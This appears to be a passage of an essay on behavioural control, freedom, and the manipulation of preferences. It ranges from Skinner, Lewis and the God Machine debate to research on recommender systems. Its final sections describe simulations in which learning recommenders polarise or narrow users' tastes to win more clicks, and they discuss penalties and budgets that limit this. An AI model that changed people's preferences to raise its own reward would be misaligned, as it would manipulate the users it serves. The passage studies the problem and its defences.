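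Rogers and Skinner at least agreed that psychologists were learning to control people. Chomsky thought this was mostly bluff. He argued that Skinner's claims about society are false if words such as "reinforcement" keep their exact laboratory meanings, and only restate what everybody already knew if the words are read loosely.

Chomsky's main test case was persuasion. Skinner wanted his book to persuade readers to give behavioural technologists more scope. A reinforcer has to follow the act it strengthens, so reading the book could reinforce this act only if people read it as a result of having done so. They read it beforehand, so the reading can't be the reinforcer. Skinner also described persuasion as pointing to attractive consequences. Chomsky objected that an argument would then work just as well with its steps in random order, whereas a rational person cares whether the conclusion follows.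 Skinner attributed deduction to a long history of using language, which Chomsky dismissed as hand-waving.

The loose reading is no better. Skinner translated "you should read *David Copperfield*" as "you will be reinforced if you read it", which seems to mean only that you will enjoy the book. Chomsky similarly objected when Skinner equated wanting with acting. People do things out of duty without wanting to, and their conscience stops them from taking things they want. These cases show that preference and behaviour differ, a distinction Skinner had dismissed.

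If Chomsky is right that Skinner's theory fails, there is much less reason to worry about automated control. A science that cannot explain how one person changes another's mind is unlikely to produce a machine that can control whole populations. Critics who call Skinner's technology worthless cannot consistently fear that it will bring about *1984*. Chomsky avoided this inconsistency by arguing that the danger lay in the doctrine, because rulers who believe that people are malleable and that freedom is a superstition have an excuse to control them by ordinary means. He compared this with nineteenth-century racial science, which described the Chinese as malleable and so fit for a superior race to control.

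He also conceded that nobody doubts that ordinary means, such as threats of violence or a pattern of deprivation and reward, can control behaviour. A tyrant who gives jobs only to the obedient will get obedience from most people, though some may refuse. Nothing in Skinner's principles would stop a university from promoting only those who say approved things, because this would punish nobody. The results from wards and prisons fit this concession well.

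Chomsky's reply also offers limited reassurance because he attacked a theory, and a system that learns by trial and error does not need one. Breeders changed dogs for thousands of years without knowing about genes. Nor would such a system have to rely on reinforcement in the laboratory sense. Chomsky thought that a doctor's argument against smoking could change behaviour at least as well as any arrangement of rewards, and chatbots can produce arguments. His reply therefore weakens the case for fearing control through rewards more than the case for fearing control through chatbots.

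### Power over later generations

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis supposed that a science of conditioning would succeed and asked who would then hold the power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes and criticises the book at length in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*.

Lewis argued that every technique for managing nature is also one that some people can use on others. It also gives each generation power over the next, because the young must live in the world their elders have arranged. If people in one age, say the hundredth century, learn to decide what their descendants will value, everyone born later will be weaker, whatever machines they own, because somebody has already settled what they will do with them. Lewis expected only a few hundred people in that dominant age to hold this power, and he called them the conditioners.

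Teachers have always tried to shape the young, but Lewis argued that the new conditioning would differ because older teachers had lived under the same moral law as their pupils. He called this law the Tao and believed it was objective and recognised by cultures everywhere. A Roman father who believed that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country, and taught his son so, was passing on something that bound him too, much as old birds teach young birds to fly. A father who does not believe it, but finds it useful for his son to, is more like a poultry-keeper, who shapes young birds "for purposes of which the birds know nothing".

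The conditioners would treat everyone who came after them as a poultry-keeper treats birds. They could not consult their sense of duty, because they would be manufacturing duty and deciding whether to keep making it. Lewis thought that only impulse would be left to guide them, most likely a wish for their own pleasure. Frazier, Skinner's fictional founder, comes close to confirming this in a speech that Time reprinted, where he admits to having had only one idea in his life, "the idea of having my own way".

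In the strongest form of the worry, a numerical reward replaces the conditioners' impulses, and whoever chose the reward may not have thought about what people should value.

### When shaping someone's values is wrong

Carlsmith thinks Lewis is partly right. If there is an objective morality, conditioners who ignore it may turn later generations into something hideous. Even if they happen to do right, they impose their own will instead of answering to a standard that binds everyone. But Lewis said almost nothing about what people should do if there is no such morality. The frightening prospect of tyranny without the Tao is not evidence that the Tao exists. Lewis's charge is also too broad. If all influence without the Tao treats people as a poultry-keeper treats birds, then the charge applies even to parents who teach their children to share if the Tao does not exist.

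If values are neither true nor false, it is still hard to say how moral argument differs from conditioning, since both make another mind more like one's own. The obvious remedy, influencing people only in ways they would endorse, is incomplete because some influence has to come before a person has an outlook from which to endorse it. Carlsmith argues that a small child has no settled outlook to consult, and that even adults are still partly unformed.

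He nonetheless denies that shaping values must be tyranny. He imagines choosing whether to create Alice, who wants as many paperclips as possible, or Bob, who loves joy and beauty. Creating Bob, he argues, is quite different from breaking into Alice's house while she sleeps and altering her brain, because Alice would object and Bob is glad to exist. Nor is Bob less free because his creator foresaw what he would do. Bob can think for as long as he likes, nobody coerces him, and he acts on his own wishes, just as he would if the same brain had come about by chance. This is an application of compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even though it has causes.

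Bob's case is reassuring mainly about people who do not exist yet. A system that changes its present users is doing something closer to altering Alice. For such cases Carlsmith relies on norms that most people already hold and that do not depend on the Tao. Under these norms, it matters whether people consent, understand what they are getting into and are free to stay out, and how the influence reaches them. He is happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but would refuse to let them do so by adjusting his brain directly. People who believe in an objective morality need these norms as much as anyone, since knowing the moral truth would not entitle them to rewire others until they saw it too.

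Carlsmith allows for emergencies. If the only way to stop a Nazi from killing five children were to fire a dart that made him permanently kind, Carlsmith would think it permissible because the man is about to commit murder. A difference in values alone would not give anyone the right to fire the dart at a law-abiding neighbour who stacks boxes of paperclips in her garden.

Carlsmith argues, much as Skinner did, that someone who declines to influence future values leaves them to chance, natural selection and whoever else is trying to shape them. He sees no reason in principle to prefer these. But he does not accept contentment as proof that all is well, because a dictator who filled the future with happy, loyal copies of himself could still be a tyrant over it. Carlsmith's norms also give a way to judge the girl's practice app. She agrees to use it and can put it down, but she does not know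 how it is learning to influence her.

### Skinner's methods in the hands of firms

Shoshana Zuboff argues in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* that technology companies already hold this control. As Audrey Watters summarises the argument in *Agents versus Agency*, firms have built the technology of behaviour that Skinner called for, and use it to shape what people watch, post and click. Skinner wanted a better world, but the firms want profit, which they earn from what Watters calls a futures market for human behaviour.

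Some critics reply that Zuboff overstates the power of these methods. According to Watters, who has written a history of teaching machines, they argue that cognitive science displaced behaviourism decades ago, with Chomsky's help, that operant conditioning is ineffective, and that people keep the will to choose. They conclude that if Skinner was wrong, Zuboff must be too. Watters answers that behaviourism lost its place in psychology departments but is still everywhere in computing. She adds that many people refuse to give up the idea that computers make us free, although computing began in military command and control.

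The critics' inference is weak. Chomsky refuted, at most, a general theory of human behaviour, and the patients at Anna worked for their tokens whether or not the theory was true. But Watters's answer shows only that firms use behavioural methods, not how well those methods work. The firms' success does not settle that question, since a company can make a lot of money by predicting what people will buy without changing what they want. Watters also makes conditioning look more common than it is by treating nudges as a form of it, even though some nudges, such as default settings, reward nobody.

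## Thought experiments: the difference between peaceful people and free people

Only experiments can show how well behavioural methods work. Philosophers can set that question aside by imagining a method that never fails and that nobody uses for profit. They can then ask whether people made peaceful by such a method would have lost anything worth keeping.

### A machine that stops only the worst acts

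The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson invented the best-known method of this kind, the God Machine. Their paper *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (2012) describes an imagined future in which genetically altered neurons emit light signals. According to *The God Machine* (Pastwa, 2025), an optical network that has replaced mobile phones picks up these signals and passes them to a self-learning computer. The computer can therefore detect what everyone believes, wants and intends.

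The machine leaves most decisions alone. But if a man is about to decide to commit murder, rape or torture, or has just decided to, it changes his mind within nanoseconds or makes him forget the idea, without his noticing. He can still shoplift and cheat on his taxes. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) regard any interference with freedom as bad in itself, so only the prevention of something worse can justify it. It is less clear which acts would meet that standard. Pastwa's list of the acts the machine would prevent includes drunk driving.

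Persson and Savulescu doubt that anyone will build the machine in the foreseeable future, if ever. They ask whether most people have any rational grounds for their revulsion at the idea. They point out that billions of people are comfortable with a God who reads every mind, and that nobody accuses him of invading their privacy.

Their interest in such extreme measures comes from a fear of mass killing. In the 2012 paper, Savulescu and Persson trace the danger to human evolution. People evolved in small groups with simple tools, and they still care mostly about those close to them and about the near future, although their technology now affects the whole planet. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, add that people can now wipe out life on Earth, and that moral education is probably not enough to stop them. They had set out the argument in 2008:

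1. It is easier to do great harm than to do equally great good.
2. As science advances, small groups and even individuals become able to kill millions, for example with an engineered strain of smallpox.
3. In a population of billions, a few people will want to.
4. No existing method of making people morally better is strong enough to rule this out, and none is likely soon.
5. Until one exists, scientific progress is in one respect a change for the worse.

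They concluded that if safe and effective methods ever appeared, governments should make them compulsory, because a voluntary programme would miss the people who most needed it.

The bioethicist John Harris has been the most persistent critic of Persson and Savulescu. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he attacked their claim that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them. They had cited the Virginia Tech shooting of 2007, in which one man killed 32 people, and said that one can almost never save 32 lives as quickly. Harris called this absurd. He argued that someone who raises the alarm in a burning school may save more, and that in December 2009 a passenger named Jasper Schuringa jumped on a man who was trying to blow up an airliner carrying 290 people to Detroit. Harris is right about the speed of rescues. But rescues on this scale happen only when a danger already exists,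 and rescuers would have to succeed every time to prevent mass killing.

### The freedom to fall

Harris's main objection comes from Milton. In *Paradise Lost*, God says that he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris takes this to mean that God could have made people unable to fall only by taking away their freedom. For Harris, freedom lies in being able to know what is good and still not do it. He writes that "There is no virtue in doing what you must", so removing that freedom would also remove virtue.

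Harris does not object to making people better. He recommends the old methods, such as raising children to imagine how their conduct feels to others, and would add anything that improves thinking in general. Racial prejudice, for example, usually rests on false beliefs, which evidence and argument can correct.

Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, finds "freedom to fall" ambiguous because it may mean either the freedom to do wrong or the freedom to choose to do wrong. A prison wall removes much of the freedom to do wrong but not the freedom to choose it. The God Machine removes both, though only for the gravest acts.

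Persson and Savulescu answer with a case adapted from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Suppose you weigh the reasons and decide to do the right thing. Unknown to you, your brain contains a mechanism that would have forced you to make this decision if you had been about to decide otherwise, but it never activated. You decided for the same reasons as a person with an ordinary brain, so you seem to deserve the same praise, even though you could not have chosen wrongly. If that is correct, the God Machine does not reduce the virtue of ordinary decent people.

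Harris compared this kind of control to sitting in a room without knowing that someone has locked the door. Persson and Savulescu replied that a person who wants to stay there stays freely. In *Moral Blindness* (2016), Harris then offered two cases where the loss of freedom is easier to feel. In one, a government secretly cancels your passport, but you happen never to travel. In the other, a seriously ill woman keeps a lethal dose of painkillers in case life becomes unbearable. Somebody swaps them for sugar pills, but she dies naturally without reaching for them. Harris thinks both people have lost a freedom, whether or not they ever find out.

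Both sides seem to be right, because they are answering different questions. Persson and Savulescu's point is that you can do something freely even if nothing else was possible, which matters for praise and blame. Harris's point, that you can lose a freedom even if you act no differently, matters more for deciding what powers a government or a machine should have over people.

*Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* raises the problem that people living under the God Machine could not properly credit themselves or one another for refraining from terrible acts. Because the machine works unnoticed, a man who has not killed his rival cannot tell whether his conscience or the computer stopped him.

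Harris also complained that people would no longer learn from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from petty theft. For the worst acts, they think the harm outweighs the lesson, and they quote Ivan Karamazov, who tells his brother about a couple who tormented their small daughter and asks why anyone should learn about good and evil through such suffering. This is the best part of their case, because the freedom to fall belongs to the attacker, and a murderer who uses it takes away all of the victim's freedom.

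Persson and Savulescu concede that the God Machine goes further than the law. People can break the law if they will risk the punishment, but the machine removes even the ability to do certain things. They also don't count it as moral enhancement, by which they mean strengthening people's motivation to do what is right, for instance by enabling them to feel more sympathy when they have reason to, because the machine doesn't strengthen that motivation. Harris accused them of retreating from their 2008 position, when they had wanted to *ensure* that nobody committed mass murder. He also thought that they now contradicted themselves by speaking of motivating people to do right instead of absolutely preventing them from doing wrong, while still defending a machine that would prevent them. In *Enharrisment*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) answered that they were discussing two different things. They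 argued that the God Machine undermines freedom and is not moral enhancement, but might still be justified, because freedom has to be weighed against other values such as well-being.

In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, a reply to Harris, the philosopher Thomas Douglas accepts that a moral enhancement that gave him a powerful desire to donate to charity might restrict his freedom. But he says that one that reduced his emotional biases, or his temptation to act against his own moral judgement, would not necessarily do so.

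By 2016, neither side denied that the God Machine would take away some freedom, but they disagreed about how much that freedom is worth. Savulescu and Persson had said in their 2012 paper, quoted in the review *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, that the absence of victims would outweigh any loss. This is hard to dispute if the machine does only what they describe.

### Who decides what counts as moral

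Robert Sparrow thinks the more serious threat to freedom comes from the people in charge. In *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, he first points out that philosophers disagree about what being "more moral" means. Someone who judges conduct by its results may be satisfied with a drug that fills people with love for their neighbours, while a follower of Kant will ask whether they now act for the right reasons. Feelings that help in one situation also do harm in another. Ecstasy, for example, encourages compassion, but it could make people behave worse when their duty is to distant strangers rather than the friends beside them.

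Whoever ran an actual programme would therefore have to decide how much altruism people should have, and how much sense of justice. Even if most voters approved, they would be imposing their answer on the rest. Sparrow expects dictators would soon produce bogus science to show that they were morally superior and ought to rule. He also thinks a government would find it much easier to make people docile than to make them act for good reasons.

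Sparrow then applies an argument by the political philosopher Philip Pettit to the God Machine. Pettit imagines a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave does as he likes, yet he is not free, because the master could stop him at any moment. Similarly, a machine that can change a murderer's mind could change anyone's mind about anything. Sparrow concludes that it would take away people's freedom altogether, including the freedom of those whose minds it never changes.

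That conclusion depends on whether anyone can restrain the machine. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review it regularly and decide borderline cases. But some acts, such as killing and torturing innocent people, would be permanently forbidden, and others permanently permitted. If the assembly were about to reclassify one of these acts, the machine would interfere with its decision. Persson and Savulescu defend this limit on democracy by citing Hitler's rise to power in 1933.

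The permanent list of permitted acts would protect citizens against a machine that gradually forbade more, but nobody could check whether the protection worked. A legislator whose mind the machine had changed would not notice, and would sincerely vote to keep the rules. The strongest form of the worry requires this lack of correction, which the designers here have built in on purpose.

### The Little Alex argument

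Anthony Burgess described a much cruder cure in his novel *A Clockwork Orange* (1962). Alex is fifteen and leads a gang that robs, beats and rapes people for fun. He goes to prison for killing an old woman, and later agrees to an experimental treatment because it will get him out early. For two weeks, doctors inject him with a drug that makes him sick and clamp his eyelids open while he watches films of extreme violence. This is classical conditioning, in which two events occur together until one produces the response to the other. It differs from operant conditioning because the sickness doesn't depend on what Alex does.

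By the end of the treatment, the thought of hurting someone makes Alex ill, though he still wants to do it. In a demonstration for officials, an actor insults and hits him, and Alex licks the man's shoe to make the nausea go away. He can no longer defend himself, so his former victims take revenge. He also can't bear to listen to Beethoven, whose music accompanied one of the films. The prison chaplain had wondered beforehand whether a man who chooses evil might be in some way better than one who has goodness forced on him.

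The philosopher Michael Hauskeller thinks the answer can be yes. In *Is It Desirable to Be Able to Do the Undesirable?* (2017), he defends the view, which he admits looks paradoxical, that under certain circumstances the bad can be better than the good. His argument from Alex's case runs roughly like this:

1. The treatment makes Alex harmless by taking away his ability to choose between good and evil.
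2. Something bad has happened to him, even though the streets are safer.
3. What makes it bad is the loss of that ability, which is valuable in itself.
4. Moral enhancement that made wrongdoing impossible would take the same ability away from everyone.
5. A world without evil could therefore be worse than one in which people are free to do evil and sometimes do it.

John Danaher (2018), in *Moral Enhancement and Moral Freedom*, rejects this argument. He denies that moral freedom is valuable in itself. He thinks freedom is more likely a catalyst that makes good things better and bad things worse. A gift means more when the giver could have kept the money, and a killing is worse when the killer chose it than when he was hypnotised into it. On this view, Alex's freedom made his crimes worse, so its loss is not automatically a loss to the world. Danaher also denies that moral enhancement has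 to take away moral freedom. A treatment that helped Alex understand what he was doing to people would be very different from the one he received.

Most readers will agree that something bad has happened to Alex, but that claim is also less useful than it looks, because they have many reasons to agree. The doctors torture him, he loses the music he loves, he cannot protect himself, and politicians use him for publicity. To find out how much the loss of choice matters by itself, one would have to remove all of this from the story. The result would be close to the God Machine, about which people's reactions are much less settled.

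Burgess also has Alex turn away from violence without conditioning. The doctors reverse the treatment after he tries to kill himself, and in the last chapter he grows bored with violence and starts to imagine having a son. American editions left this chapter out for more than twenty years. The chapter makes the novel partly about a change that Alex could undergo only if he was able to choose.

### Three accounts of freedom, applied to four people

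Much of the disagreement comes from using "free" in different senses. Harris relies on what we can call the alternatives account, under which a person is free to the extent that she could do something else. Under the endorsement account, she is free if she acts from desires that she approves of on reflection and acquired in a way she would accept if she knew about it. Sparrow takes the non-domination account from Pettit, under which she is free if nobody has unchecked power to interfere with her, whether or not anyone uses it.

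These four people live peacefully: a citizen under the God Machine who has never planned anything terrible, Alex after his treatment, a contented resident of a planned community such as Walden Two, and an adult whose parents raised her well.

| Person | Alternatives: could this person do otherwise? | Endorsement: does this person accept the desires and their origin? | Non-domination: is this person safe from unchecked power? |
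|---|---|---|---|
| The God Machine's citizen | Yes, apart from a few terrible acts | Yes | No, unless people can inspect and change the machine |
| Alex after treatment | Barely, where violence is concerned | No | No |
| Contented resident | Yes, if she can leave | She says so, but her training shaped her answer | Only if residents can remove the planners |
| Well-raised adult | Yes | Usually | Yes, as far as her parents are concerned |

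Alex is unfree on all three accounts. He agreed to the treatment, but he was in prison and did not understand what it would do to him. His case is a powerful example of control, but it is a poor guide to hard cases because it does not help us choose between the accounts.

The accounts differ on the God Machine's citizen. She has nearly all the options she had before, and her desires are her own, so only the non-domination account gives much reason to object to her position. If the machine has changed a man's decision to commit murder, he is worse off than she is on the endorsement account, because his new intention came from outside and he doesn't know it. He might be an exception if he had asked for the machine beforehand. Sparrow accepts that people can sometimes gain autonomy by taking drugs to control themselves. He says that, at worst, one could call this the tyranny of an earlier self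 over a later one.

The resident is harder to distinguish from the well-raised adult, because other people formed both of them before they could judge, and both are glad of the result. Sparrow, following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, says the difference is in how they were influenced. A parent who teaches a child right from wrong is speaking to a future equal. The parent should be able to give reasons that the child ought to accept, and the child may one day have a better argument. Someone who alters another person's brain treats that person as an object, and the only question is whether the alteration works. Sparrow thinks this difference matters even if both methods leave identical traces in the brain.

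Real parents do not always live up to this. Sparrow admits in a note that moral education may include brute conditioning, and most children have earned a treat by behaving well. The difference between a good upbringing and a planned community is therefore partly a matter of degree. It becomes clearer when the children grow up, in whether they can argue with their parents, move away and raise their own children differently. A resident who could argue with the planners, leave, raise her children differently and vote the planners out would have much the same freedom as a well-raised adult. Otherwise, her contentment would show only that the training had worked.

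Neither the endorsement account nor the non-domination account deals easily with the strongest form of the worry. People whose desires have changed may sincerely endorse the change, and if nobody intended it, there may seem to be no master. Pettit's example of the slave suggests a partial answer, because a firm that can alter its software whenever it likes has power over its users even if it never means to reshape them.

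### When people behave like simple machines

Alan Turing proposed a test of whether a machine can pass for a human being. In *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018), the law professor Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger propose the reverse, a test of whether an environment leads people to behave like simple machines, which give the same response whenever they receive the same stimulus. This test does not depend on anyone's intentions or contentment. One of their examples is the online contract. When the box appears, people click "I agree" without reading, which is sensible enough each time because they cannot negotiate the terms. Frischmann and Selinger worry about how much of life could come to work in the same way.

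Their test easily picks out Alex, because a violent thought makes him sick every time, and the sickness makes him submit. The God Machine's citizen does well in almost everything she does. But predictability alone cannot be the problem, because good people are also predictable. A well-raised adult will refuse to torture a child however often somebody asks her.

Sparrow argues that people act for the right reasons only if they would have acted differently had the reasons been different. The well-raised adult will not hit a stranger in the street but may hit one who is attacking her, whereas Alex cannot hit either. Making people resemble simple machines is a problem because they stop noticing differences that ought to change what they do. An experimenter could look for this by changing the reasons and watching whether the behaviour changes.

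Peace and freedom need not conflict when people are peaceful because they see why they should be, or because they obey laws that they can challenge and repeal. A machine that blocked only murder and torture would take away some freedom, but many people might reasonably accept that loss if they could trust the machine and switch it off. The conflict becomes serious when peace depends on people being unable to respond to new reasons or change the arrangement they live under. Calm behaviour looks the same in all these cases. Some programs have made groups more co-operative in short experiments, but such a program might be helping members see what they gain from co-operating or training them to go along with anything. Finding out which would require giving them a good reason to refuse and seeing whether they did.

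## Formal models and simulations: when a learning system gains by changing its users

The God Machine changes minds because its designers programmed it to prevent certain crimes. In the strongest form of the worry, a system has no such instructions and changes people because changed people bring it more reward. Stuart Russell made the best-known claim of this kind in *Human Compatible* (2019). He observed that social media companies typically reward their recommenders for clicks. Rather than just learning what users like and supplying it, he thought, a recommender would do better by making users more predictable, because it could then show them things they were almost sure to click. He argued that the software would push users towards political extremes, since people with extreme views tend to be more predictable, and he counted the resurgence of fascism among the results.

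Critics objected that Russell gave no evidence that any of this was happening. Changing someone's tastes is hard, and a recommender can usually gain more by learning what the person already likes. It may also gain many extra clicks by introducing someone to a new channel, which changes what they know about but not what they want. These are good objections to the practice premise's claim about existing feeds. They don't settle whether a system could gain by changing people, and a short calculation shows that it could.

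### A worked example

Suppose a user has broad tastes and clicks on half of the varied items that a recommender shows. If the recommender instead shows only items on one theme, the user clicks on just 40 per cent of them at first, but each one shown has a 20 per cent chance of permanently narrowing the user's tastes to that theme. Once their tastes narrow, the user clicks on 90 per cent of these items.

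Let g, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that the recommender gives to each next step's reward. If g is 0.9, a click on the next item counts for 0.9 of a click now, and a click on the one after that counts for 0.81. If g is 0, the system is myopic. A recommender that always serves the user's broad tastes expects 0.5 + 0.5g + 0.5g² and so on, which adds up to

0.5 / (1 − g).

Now let V be the total for a recommender that sets about changing the user. The first narrow item brings 0.4 clicks. There is then a 20 per cent chance that the user has changed and will bring 0.9/(1 − g) from the next step on, and an 80 per cent chance that the recommender is back where it started. So V = 0.4 + g × [0.2 × 0.9/(1 − g) + 0.8V], and solving for V gives

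V = (0.4 + 0.18g/(1 − g)) / (1 − 0.8g).

Changing the user is worth more than serving the user once g, the weight given to later steps, exceeds 5/9 (about 0.56). This is because each narrow item loses a tenth of a click now but brings a one-in-five chance of an extra 0.4 clicks at every later step. At g = 0.9, changing the user is worth 7.2 clicks and serving the user is worth 5.

The result depends heavily on the numbers, as the table shows. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

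| Assumption | Changing the user wins if g is above |
|---|---|
| As stated | 0.56 |
| Narrowed tastes have a 50% chance of broadening again after each item | 0.77 |
| A changed user clicks on 55% of narrow items, not 90% | 0.91 |
| Each narrow item has a 1% chance of changing the user, not 20% | 0.96 |
| The recommender can find varied items that the user clicks 85% of the time | 0.98 |

The last row gives a numerical example of the critics' point that a recommender already serving people well has little to gain by changing them. Even a temporary change can benefit the system, provided it lasts long enough for the gains to make up for what the system loses by causing it.

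The example also assumes that nobody leaves. If one narrowed user in twenty quit for good after each item, the system would still gain by changing users at g = 0.9 but not at g = 0.95. Planning further ahead can therefore protect users, because a system that plans for years loses more when it drives people away. The system gains most from changing users if they stay, and contented users probably would stay.

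### Whether training would find the strategy

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, used simulated readers of political news to test whether a learning system would discover user tampering, their name for influencing people's opinions or tastes in order to win more engagement later. They detect it by comparing the recommender with a hypothetical version trained in a world where its suggestions had no effect on what users later wanted. If the two would make different suggestions in even one situation, the real recommender is exploiting its influence.

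Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that offered each reader 30 articles in sequence, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing reader began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on either of the others. Drawing on research into social media, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that articles from the opposing side make people keener on articles from their own side. The recommender's only data were the articles it had shown and the reader's clicks. It learned by Q-learning, a standard kind of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of each action's long-term reward.

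The strategy it learned had three stages. For about the first quarter of the session, it tried out articles to find out whether the reader leaned left or right. In the second quarter, it mostly showed left-wing and right-wing readers articles from the opposing side, which they seldom clicked. In the second half, it gave them articles from their own side, which they now clicked more often. It showed centrists what they already liked, because its choices had no noticeable effect on their tastes. It used the same three stages with kinds of reader not included in its training.

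The strategy gained little, however. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a crude rule that picks articles at random for the first third of the session and then stays with whichever source has done best. The rule earned a similar reward and polarised readers only by accident. A firm might lose very little by ruling the strategy out, but it would have to do so deliberately, since training led to the same strategy each time Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated it. They had also built the polarising effect into their simulated readers, so the simulation shows what a recommender would do with such an effect, not whether real readers respond that way.

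### Making the system short-sighted

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that setting g to zero is not enough to stop a recommender from changing its users, although a myopic recommender would leave the user in the worked example alone. They studied learning systems that change the data they will later receive. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better, by making its users easier to predict, or by driving away the users it predicts badly. Driving people away doesn't change anyone's tastes, but a firm might find it hard to tell the two apart from its statistics alone.

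They call an incentive hidden when it exists but the system does not learn to act on it. In one of their tests, a program plays each round of a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the program's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. A program that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, and one that never does averages minus half a point. A program that learns only from the current round's score should never cooperate, and the ordinary programs almost never did.

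Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many copies of a program learn side by side and the trainer periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each copy still learned only from the current round, but in large populations the programs often came to cooperate. Copies that happened to cooperate had set up better later rounds for themselves, so they scored well and the trainer copied them. A myopic version of Q-learning went wrong for another reason. In three runs out of five, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It had usually cooperated in the round before, so its estimates wrongly included the earlier move's benefit in the value of the current one.

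The same thing happened in a toy news recommender whose simulated users grew more interested in whatever it put at the top. Population-based training made its predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. Only recommenders with accuracy above 60 per cent showed the extra drift.

Ordinary product testing could have a similar effect. Suppose a firm trains twenty versions of a myopic recommender and every three months keeps the one whose users click most. This selection favours versions that have made their users easier to please over those three months, even though none of the versions plans ahead.

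Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. The trainer keeps moving each program to a different copy of the environment, so that it doesn't benefit from the changes it has made. This brought the programs in the small tests close to ordinary behaviour, with a few exceptions, but it did not work well in the toy recommender.

A myopic system can also change people without any incentive to do so, even a hidden one. In the worked example, suppose that the user clicks on 55 per cent of narrow items from the beginning. A myopic recommender will then show narrow items because they get more clicks today, and the user's tastes will still narrow. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) reports this effect in a simulation where users adapted their tastes to the content they expected to receive. A far-sighted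 recommender moved nearly everyone's tastes to one spot, and a myopic one moved them in the same direction, but less strongly.

Accidental drift of this kind does not quite fit the strongest form of the worry, because training has not favoured the change, though it may still trouble the people whose tastes have changed. The size and direction of the drift depend on what is popular and how people react to it.

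### Putting a price or a limit on change

If making the system short-sighted is not enough, designers could measure how much it changes users and penalize it for that. Kasirzadeh and Evans discuss one way, which is to model a user's tastes at the start and reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts, whatever the user does. The recommender then gains nothing by changing the user. But if she becomes interested in politics for reasons of her own, it will keep making recommendations based on her old tastes.

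Carroll and colleagues tried to account for natural changes in taste and to forecast a recommender's effects before its release. They trained a network on records of what past users had seen and chosen. The network uses a user's history to estimate her current tastes and predict her choice from the next set of items. Designers can then add that choice to the history and repeat the process to forecast how her tastes would develop under the new recommender. The records don't show tastes directly, so designers have to assume how tastes lead to choices.

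Designers cannot learn from a forecast alone which changes are bad. Instead of defining bad changes directly, Carroll and colleagues used two sets of tastes that they considered fairly safe as reference points. The first was the tastes users began with, and the second was the tastes they would have developed if the recommender had picked items at random, which stands in for life without a recommender. They then asked how much users would have valued the items they chose if they had held each of these sets of tastes. A penalised recommender has to do well by both reference points as well as by users' current tastes.

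| Recommender | Value of chosen items by current tastes | By starting tastes | By tastes after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender without a penalty scored highest when judged by the tastes it had given people, but slightly below zero when judged by the tastes they started with. The penalty corrected this but reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper describes that loss as slight, but it is nearly 30 per cent. A firm that depends on engagement is unlikely to accept it without a law or a revolt by its users.

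These figures use the simulated users' true tastes, which no real firm could know. When the researchers used the network's forecasts instead, the penalised system still scored higher, but the forecasts overrated the unpenalised one, putting its total over the three measures at 8.9 when it was really 6.3. The researchers had also chosen a setting in which a far-sighted system would gain by changing people. In 2022, they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice.

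A cap is another possibility. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, a workshop paper, start from the view that systems cannot avoid influencing what people want, and propose budgets for how much they may do so. Let Δ(t) be the distance between the preferences that people would be expected to have at step t under the system and those they would have at the same step under some baseline. They set two limits:

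- Total influence: Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B
- Influence at each step: Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t

B is the budget for the total shift up to step T, and δ is the largest shift allowed at any single step. The total suits a worry about lasting change because it counts a shift again at every step for which it lasts. A small but permanent change therefore keeps using up the budget, while a passing enthusiasm uses little of it.

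The second limit restricts the size of the gap, not how fast it grows, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on speed. If δ is 2, the limit allows a system to move someone by 2 in a single step, but a system that moves the person by 0.1 a step will break it after twenty steps. A speed limit would restrict how much the gap can grow from one step to the next.

Both limits compare average preferences, so they can miss changes that cancel each other out. The recommender that pushed left-wing readers to the left and right-wing readers to the right could leave the average unchanged. Designers would have to apply the limits separately to each kind of user or, better still, to each person.

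The scheme also depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline for a tutoring program, and they concede that non-interference is a poor one for someone whose current path involves addiction or violence. They present the scheme as a sketch, with no experiments and no method for choosing B or δ.

### Which preferences should count

Penalties and budgets limit how much a system changes people, but they do not determine whether the person before or after the change should judge the result. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the mathematics of reinforcement learning to deal with this. The standard model has a set of situations, a set of actions, rules for how actions lead from one situation to another, and one fixed reward function that scores each step. The paper's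 version has a reward function for each state that a person's mind might be in, and the system's actions can change that state. Somebody must then decide which function scores each step.

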